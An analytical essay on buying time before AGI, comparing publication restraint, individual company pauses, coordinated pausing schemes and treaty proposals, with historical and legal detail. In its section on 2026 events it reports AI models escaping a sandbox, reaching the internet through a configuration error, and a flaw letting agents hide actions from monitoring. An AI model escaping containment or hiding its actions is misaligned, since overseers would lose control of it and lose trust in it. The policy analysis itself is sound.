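| A clear subject | Reviewers could look for papers on uranium and neutrons | Capabilities research overlaps with safety research and ordinary software |
| A likely end date | Scientists expected secrecy to end with the war | Nobody knows how long making AGI safe will take |

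AI research comes closest to meeting these conditions when only a few companies can afford to test a method. Managers and lawyers at each of those companies approve papers, so the companies control what gets published more strictly than any journal does. For ideas that a student can test on a few chips, AI looks much more like an ordinary open science.

The shared enemy may have mattered most. Breit's plan closely resembled the one Joliot had rejected a year earlier, but by June 1940 German troops had defeated the French army. Ernest Lawrence, head of Berkeley's nuclear laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. AI researchers might also change their minds after a disaster, though by then many dangerous methods could already be public.

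The physicists' system also didn't stay voluntary. Wellerstein told Grace that individual restraint gave way to review by journals, then to civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 to military secrecy. The people who introduced each stage expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlasted the war. A government may likewise one day take over a review system that AI researchers set up.

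### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's refusal is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave it in a 2016 paper. When several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, the group with the most favourable view of the action decides for all of them. The action then happens too often, even if every group means well, because somebody is likely to overestimate its benefits.

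If n groups have the same result, and each independently has a probability p of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a result, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For that figure to fall below 10%, each group's chance of publishing would have to be about 0.5%, so a norm among 20 groups needs almost perfect compliance.

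Only groups that already have the result count toward n. A method that only one laboratory has found is fairly safe from the curse, but the risk grows as others rediscover it. The risk also grows over time, because a group that withholds a paper this year must decide again next year. If two groups have a result, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it in any given year, the chance that it stays unpublished for five years is 35%.

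The formula also assumes that groups decide independently, which they rarely do. Researchers who read the same arguments and fear the same critics may all hold back, in which case the risk is lower than 88%. But they may also all publish, especially once someone has broken the norm.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a group in this position defer to the others instead of relying on its own judgment. If the 20 groups voted, and each independently had a 10% chance of favouring publication, the chance of a majority for publishing would be less than one in a million. In March 1939, Fermi disagreed with his colleagues but deferred to their decision. His deference didn't help, because Joliot was not part of the vote.

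Voting would be difficult in AI because groups would have to reveal that they had a result before they could vote on it, and few companies would tell their rivals. A group that wanted to publish could also refuse to take part. Wasil and colleagues use the unilateralist's curse to argue against open publication: even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very careful, the remaining 10% may be the most likely to train and release dangerous models, and public papers help them too.

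### Careers and commercial rivalry

Companies already have a commercial reason to withhold their best methods, as DeepMind's embargo shows, so universities would have to make most of the sacrifice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Of those with known author affiliations, 68% had academic authors and 11% had industry authors.

Academics need papers to get jobs and grants. Szilard recognised this problem in 1940, when he suggested paying extra salary to young physicists who agreed not to publish. Breit's system instead protected physicists' claims to priority, much like the time-stamped repository that Wasil and colleagues propose. But a time stamp is little use to a doctoral student who needs a job now, because a hiring committee can't read the withheld paper to judge its quality.

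Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody else will publish her result within a year, and that whoever publishes first gets all the credit. By waiting a year, she would lose 60% of the credit on average. If a time stamp would preserve half the credit, she would lose 30%, which is still a large loss. The more likely she thinks others are to publish, the more she expects to lose by waiting, so doubts about whether others will follow the norm can make it collapse.

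Commercial secrecy is also an unreliable norm. Wasil and colleagues note that papers help companies attract investors and talented researchers. A company that has fallen behind has another reason to publish, because giving everyone a method similar to the leader's can weaken the leader's advantage. Companies are therefore most likely to break a norm of withholding when they are behind, and they may also be tempted to neglect safety then.

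### Chinese laboratories and universities

A norm followed only in the United States would leave much of the world's AI research unaffected. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most-cited AI publications for each year and tallied their authors' countries.

| Among the 100 most-cited AI publications | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With authors in the United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
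| With authors in China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

If American researchers had withheld all their papers in 2024, 54 of that year's 100 most-cited papers would still have appeared. A norm that also included China would have covered between 46 and 87 of the 100, depending on how many had authors in both countries. The figures come from a database of English-language publications, and the 2024 ranking may change as recent papers gain citations.

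Citation counts are also a poor guide to which methods help frontier developers most. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 but only six in 2024, while companies produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The leading companies' most valuable methods are mostly missing from this list, so withholding all 100 papers might slow the frontier less than their citation counts suggest.

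Chinese policy has encouraged openness. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, China's State Council urged universities to count contributions to open-source AI toward students' credits and teachers' professional recognition. Such contributions are mostly code and models rather than papers, but the plan would reward the sort of sharing that a norm of withholding is meant to discourage. Chinese developers that are behind the American leaders also have commercial reasons to share, since free models and published methods win them users and recruits abroad.

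The Chinese government could reverse this policy quickly. About a quarter of China's AI publications in 2024 came from government institutions, and in 2020 the government restricted exports of some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms. However, it would probably use such powers to protect China's own advantages, and a Chinese ban on sharing methods with Americans would not necessarily slow Chinese laboratories.

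A voluntary norm across both countries would depend partly on personal trust. Weisskopf could approach the French in 1939 because he was a close friend of a member of Joliot's team. Such ties may be getting rarer in AI. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### What the law could compel

American law restricts some research, but most of the rules are poorly suited to AI papers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government can issue renewable one-year orders to keep a patent application secret, and inventors can claim compensation. The wartime version of this system delayed follow-on inventions, at least among outsiders. But a laboratory that never applies for a patent can't receive an order, and AI researchers usually publish their methods or keep them as trade secrets.

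Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has restricted information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their materials, known as "restricted data". Lawyers describe this information as "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, even if that person never worked for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define which knowledge to restrict. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and have few civilian uses, whereas the same AI training method might improve a weapon, a translation program and a safety test.

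Outsiders can also work out restricted information from what is public. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who started from the government's official account of the bomb project and worked out more for themselves. By early 1946 they had compiled their seminar notes into a book manuscript. If a paper reports a large saving but leaves out the method, AI researchers could work out the method in a similar way.

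Export controls currently favour publication. American rules generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to share widely. A company may need a licence to send certain unpublished technology to a foreign firm, or to show it to some foreign employees in the United States, but it can usually post the same information online for everyone. The exemption protects universities, which might otherwise need licences to teach foreign students. But a university group that agreed to keep a method secret might lose its exemption and have trouble sharing the method privately with safety researchers abroad.

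The First Amendment makes a general ban on AI papers hard to defend in court. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court held that the government carries a heavy burden to justify blocking publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code too. The government might still persuade a judge to block a specific paper that would help somebody attack a power grid. It would have a much harder time blocking a paper on cheaper training because that paper, together with hundreds of others, would contribute to a dangerous race.

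Even nuclear secrets have been difficult to suppress. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped its case about six months later, after others had published similar information. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Rivals could likewise infer from a court order against an AI paper that its method was worth finding.

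Each company may keep its own research secret, but an agreement between companies to withhold research could break competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back research on pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would say that they were protecting the public, but that defence might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar one from an engineers' association, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding kept structures safe. An agreement to withhold papers restricts competition less directly than an agreement to fix prices, so the outcome is uncertain. Companies could reduce the risk by asking the government for approval in advance, or Congress could create an exemption.

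### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI would replace voluntary norms with a treaty. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. MIRI expects that countries would eventually use the switch to halt frontier AI development, perhaps for decades.

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities.

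The draft restricts research as well, because better methods would gradually make the limit on training ineffective. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take only 10²⁴ in about two years. The agreement would therefore forbid scientists from doing, not just publishing, research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This could include research on more efficient training algorithms and on ways of training a model on many small, scattered groups of chips.

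Inspectors could count chips and check how their owners use them. Checking research is harder, so the draft suggests interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would also have papers reviewed before publication. This could catch careless authors, but a secret project would not submit its papers.

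Civil libertarians would have strong reasons to object to governments tracking scientists for what they know. The ban on research would face the same free-speech challenges in American courts as a domestic law, since a treaty can't override the Constitution. The ban's boundaries would also be as hard to draw as those of capabilities research.

MIRI acknowledges some of these difficulties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says its preferred plan is incomplete, hard to implement, and would delay the benefits of AI. It rates the plan's risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, and its risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI as low. The draft agreement also acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

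The length of the halt may be the biggest problem. Breit's committee had to control one subject during a war, and the government soon took over. MIRI's agreement might have to restrain researchers for decades, in countries that distrust each other, while a successful violation became more valuable each year. Limits on chips would make cheating slower and easier to detect. But a government could obey those limits and still let a few theorists work on better algorithms, and other countries would struggle to prove that the work was happening.

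## Acting on individual laboratories compared with a general slowdown

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, so people who want to buy time can try to change what those companies do instead of asking the whole field to publish less. A company can delay AGI more by pausing training and research than by withholding its papers for the same length of time, but only if its closest rivals also pause or are far behind.

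### Persuading the people who build AI

In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that about 20% of safety researchers were working on delaying AGI rather than on technical problems, and recommended 40% to 60%. A year's delay gives every safety researcher another year to work, including the best, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. By their rough calculation, an hour spent buying time would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of safety research, though they were already revising that estimate.

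Larsen and colleagues argued that the date of AGI depends largely on how much the leaders and researchers at a few laboratories worry about an AI catastrophe, and on whether they have practical ways to respond. Worried people with good options would train fewer large models, make agreements with rivals and publish less capabilities research. They therefore saw publishing less as one result of changing a laboratory's culture. Their example of such research came from PaLM, a Google language model that trained about 15% faster by running parts of the network in parallel. At the fifteenfold yearly growth assumed earlier, a 15% gain equals about 19 days of progress.

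Their second post, *Ways to buy time*, lists ways to change that culture. Safety researchers could talk to AGI researchers one at a time, demonstrate models misbehaving, or find flaws in the safety plans that laboratories rely on. They could also bring staff from rival companies together at retreats, or help one laboratory adopt a safety standard that others might copy.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, told Larsen that people who tried to buy time usually aimed too widely. He said a sensible company selling software to hospitals finds out who at each hospital decides what to buy and calls that person, rather than advertising to everyone in medicine. He thought advocates should likewise find out who at a laboratory decides whether to publish a result, and take that person through the reasoning in detail. Wentworth also doubted that outsiders could make a whole company wiser, because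 large organisations reward work that looks valuable to managers.

Larsen agreed that specific decision-makers mattered most, but thought ordinary employees could matter too. In his example, an engineer notices during training that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and warns the managers. The managers call their closest rival, and both companies stop.

Larsen, a leading advocate of working on individual laboratories, wanted them to stop publishing capabilities research as their main immediate step. But a commenter on the discussion would have given up five managers who delayed ten papers by six months to get one who understood how hard AI safety is.

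Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, feared that much of this outreach would bring AGI closer. If people hear that AGI will be powerful and dangerous, some will want to help build it so that they have a say in how the world uses it. He also thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped those companies move faster.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to the scale of the plan. He had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on AI risk, and only two gave one that he didn't consider clearly flawed. He thought that if hundreds of people took such arguments to AGI researchers, they would mostly spread false beliefs, and the extra time probably wouldn't make up for the damage. He liked the proposals for safety standards and for coordination between laboratories, but thought people should pursue them by joining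 the laboratories' own safety and governance teams. Insiders know which standards a company could realistically adopt and aren't shut out by its confidentiality rules.

Another commenter on *Ways to buy time* replied that some people are much better at explaining than at research. Shah accepted that a few skilled people could do this well, and said he mainly objected to using hundreds of people. His advice seems sound for work that needs inside knowledge. But managers can overrule their safety teams, so insiders may still need pressure from rivals, the public or the law.

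By 2026 many people inside the laboratories were worried. OpenAI's chief scientist was among the employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. But *Pacing the Frontier* warns that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI development deliberately. Larsen and colleagues' second condition, having practical ways to respond, now looks harder to meet than the first.

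Amodei relies on competition to spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for a leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safer. He thinks even the best current safety standards are woefully inadequate, so he does not think the gains in safety justify the race to superintelligence.

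### Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described something practical that worried laboratories could do. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
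3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes work once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

Withholding papers is part of this scheme, because a published method could help somebody outside the pause build a similar model. But laboratories would withhold papers only after a failed test, and only on related research, so most researchers could keep publishing. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts may have had very different thresholds in mind.

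The scheme could take four forms. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, which is the easiest to arrange and the least reliable. They could sign a contract with penalties, though a company might prefer to pay the fine. They could all hire one auditor, who would test everyone's models and tell every developer to pause if any model failed. Or a law could require both the tests and the pauses.

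Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered a good balance between what would help and what companies might accept. If companies used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

Another weakness of such schemes, Wentworth warned, is that once a test decides whether a company can release a product, its staff have a reason to build models that pass the test without being any safer. He thought a promise not to publish would be easier to check, because anyone can see when a laboratory announces a new method.

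### Evaluators, shared limits and laws

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety. The reviewers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Evaluators can tell rivals and governments whether a company that says it has stopped has really done so, though they don't delay AGI themselves.

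OpenAI has proposed limits that rival companies would share. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on a way to score how well models predict text, and not to push models past a set score until they can monitor them well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he hasn't named a first limit, and that companies would probably need outside auditors before they trusted each other's scores. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so the limit wouldn't cover all progress.

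About a week later, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

A law could bind companies that would never volunteer. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to set stricter safety rules in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

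Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and startups can't. This is a fair objection to the audits and paperwork, but a much weaker one to the waiting period, since few startups train models that advance the frontier. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House.

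### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose one company leads by L months and stops for P months while everyone else continues. The frontier stands still until the next company catches up, so

delay to the frontier ≤ the smaller of P and L.

A company with a three-month lead that pauses for six weeks can delay the frontier by up to six weeks. If it pauses for six months, a rival overtakes it after three, and the remaining three months slow only the company that paused. If two companies are tied for the lead, a pause by one doesn't delay the frontier.

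The same rule applies to a group of companies if L is their lead over the most advanced developer that doesn't pause. Suppose the top three companies are within a month of one another and a fourth is five months behind the leader. A pause by the leader alone delays the frontier by at most a month, while a six-month pause by all three can delay it by five months.

Companies can recover some of the time lost to a pause, because chips and ideas accumulate during it. In the earlier delay model, growth in computing power supplied 59% of progress. If every company stopped all training and research for six months while its stock of chips kept growing at the usual rate, AGI would therefore arrive only about 2.4 months later, or six months later if the stock of chips stopped growing too.

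A company that postpones one training run can make up most of the lost time through its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, which means the company recovers about 94% of the lost time. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks his model slightly understates how far those capabilities are pushed back.

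*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial". He acknowledges that smaller research projects continue but expects them to offset only some of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). He may be right about the next model's release date, and Lifland may still be right that really dangerous capabilities are barely delayed.

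Lifland expects waiting periods to delay AI progress more. He models a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027, and generously assumes it applies to every small improvement in a model. The wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because a model that starts work late also delays the models it helps to build. These delays are medians from very wide ranges.

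| Measure | Delay | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month embargo on papers | 0.7 months | Papers supply 30% of progress in methods |
| Permanent withholding of papers | 2.3 months | AGI is three years away, and laboratories rediscover half the methods |
| One company stops all research for six months | 2.4 to 3 months | It leads by three months; 2.4 if its stock of chips keeps growing |
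| All leading companies stop all research for six months | 2.4 to 6 months | Nobody else catches up; 2.4 if stocks of chips keep growing |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | Anthropic's other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period (Lifland) | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | The rule lasts throughout the transition |
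| 60- to 90-day waiting period (Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same milestones | The rule covers every improvement |

The rows come from two different models, so small differences between them mean little. Stopping all research for six months clearly does more than a six-month embargo on papers, while postponing one training run does less than the embargo.

Companies can also time a pause for the months before AGI. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of safety research with capable AI assistants might be worth five to ten ordinary years, and noted that slower publishing doesn't concentrate the extra time in that period. The permanent withholding in the table lengthens a 36-month path to AGI by 2.3 months. If crunch time is the last six months, only about 0.4 months of the delay falls within it. Counting each month of crunch time as five ordinary months, the whole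 delay is worth 3.8 ordinary months, while a complete one-month pause during crunch time would be worth five.

Companies may be least willing to stop at that point, since whoever goes first will have the most to gain. A plan to pause late is therefore worth little unless an agreement or law is already in place.

### What happened when companies stopped in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment. In September, OpenAI stopped training again after another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

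During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause resembled the individual steps of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but no agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause too. Even if OpenAI was leading, the pause delayed the frontier by at most 11 days, and the security fixes were probably more valuable than that delay.

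Anthropic's delay was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment before training a more capable model. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are following. If they stay, the move could slow Anthropic's capabilities research for much longer than six weeks.

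Meanwhile, laboratories kept releasing new models. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November. All of these models came out before Amodei's essay of 30 November, so they show that competition hadn't eased, but not how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay.

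Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model gives some idea of what a company loses by holding back. Anthropic withheld the model from February to June 2026, and in October Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can keep using a model that it hasn't released, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead in the market without slowing its research.

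Investors don't seem to have minded the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced it, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Tech Trenches describes a June pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one that Anthropic would never have to keep. Anthropic's delay in November didn't depend on anyone else, but Anthropic still decides when it ends.

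### Who slows down

Persuasion works best on people who already worry about AGI, so it tends to slow careful companies first. Larsen and colleagues recognized this problem and guessed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. They thought that slowing only the most cautious developers would probably do more harm than good if very large projects were going to lead instead.

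They considered a blanket publication slowdown "robustly good" because it slows the whole field. That goes too far, since leaders lose less than followers when less research is published, and the leader may be careless. But their concern about slowing only careful companies applies more strongly now that the leading American companies are closely matched. If any of them is careless, the others have little time to spare.

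A commenter on *Ways to buy time* doubted that laboratories could hold back dangerous technology, because whenever one withheld its latest model, somebody else soon released an equally good one. Withholding papers has the same weakness, since other researchers can rediscover the results.

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models, and that people often overlook this when they assume Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and take the lead if American ones slowed down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If every American company stopped, Chinese laboratories could still learn from existing models but would have no newer ones to copy. They would probably catch up 6 to 14 months later, and would then have to advance without a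 leader to follow.

The Chinese laboratories' progress would also slow if American companies got better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

An American limit on computing power would use up part of the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts it would use up all of it. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share sets a company back less than one might expect. In the earlier delay model, halving a company's computing power sets it back about three months.

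American companies could also keep developing models but release them later. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay about the same. Research inside the American companies would continue at full speed.

Lifland thinks no American lead is long enough to make superintelligence safe, which he expects to require many years of slowdown. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Neither an American pause nor any plausible reduction in published papers would buy enough time if Lifland is right, but a few well-used months could matter a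 great deal if Amodei is.

### The two approaches side by side

| | General publication slowdown | One company pauses | All leading companies pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months gained | From a few weeks to several months | No more than its lead | Up to the length of the pause, less what companies recover afterwards |
| Careful or careless | Both, if they rely on papers | Usually a careful company | Both |
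| Leader or follower | Mostly followers | The leader | Leaders first, then followers with nothing newer to copy |
| West or China | Both, though China can still copy models | One company, usually American | Both if China joins; otherwise America first |
| Cost to outside research | High, especially for universities | Low | Low, unless companies also restrict papers and access |
| Ease of checking | Easy to spot a new paper, hard to spot private sharing | Hard without evaluators inside | Hard without evaluators and monitoring of chips |
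| Reversibility | Authors can release papers later, but can't recall them | The company can resume at once, but may not regain its lead | Companies can resume at once, perhaps with a burst of progress |
| Timing | Has to start before the important papers come out | Can wait for a warning sign | Can wait for a warning sign if an agreement already exists |

The biggest advantage of a pause is that outside researchers lose less. When a company stops training, universities keep every paper and model they already had, and the company bears most of the burden. Outsiders would lose more under Alaga and Schuett's version, because developers would also restrict models already in use and stop publishing related work, but these restrictions would end when the emergency did.

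A publication slowdown does not require anyone to know in advance which model will be dangerous, whereas a pause depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, and a test may miss it. But a pause can respond to new evidence within days.

### Secrecy before and during a pause

Leading laboratories that publish less may gain the lead they need to pause. In the earlier example, withholding research permanently added 2.7 months to their lead over three years. If their lead would otherwise have been three months, it would now be 5.7 months, and they could stop together for nearly twice as long before anyone overtook them. The two approaches can work together, but only if the leaders are willing to use the extra lead for safety.

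Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the day it starts. The one piece of earlier evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus doesn't show how much other capabilities research continued.

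Outsiders may notice if results stop improving at a company that regularly publishes its methods. When a company publishes nothing, they can't easily tell a real pause from a secret push to get ahead. That uncertainty gives rivals a strong reason to keep going, so a company that pauses to start a wider slowdown may lose its lead without slowing anyone else down.

Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped and still keep its methods secret, but they would need enough access to check everything it was doing. METR and Redwood had enough access to find serious flaws at OpenAI, but by late October they still hadn't verified the company's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.
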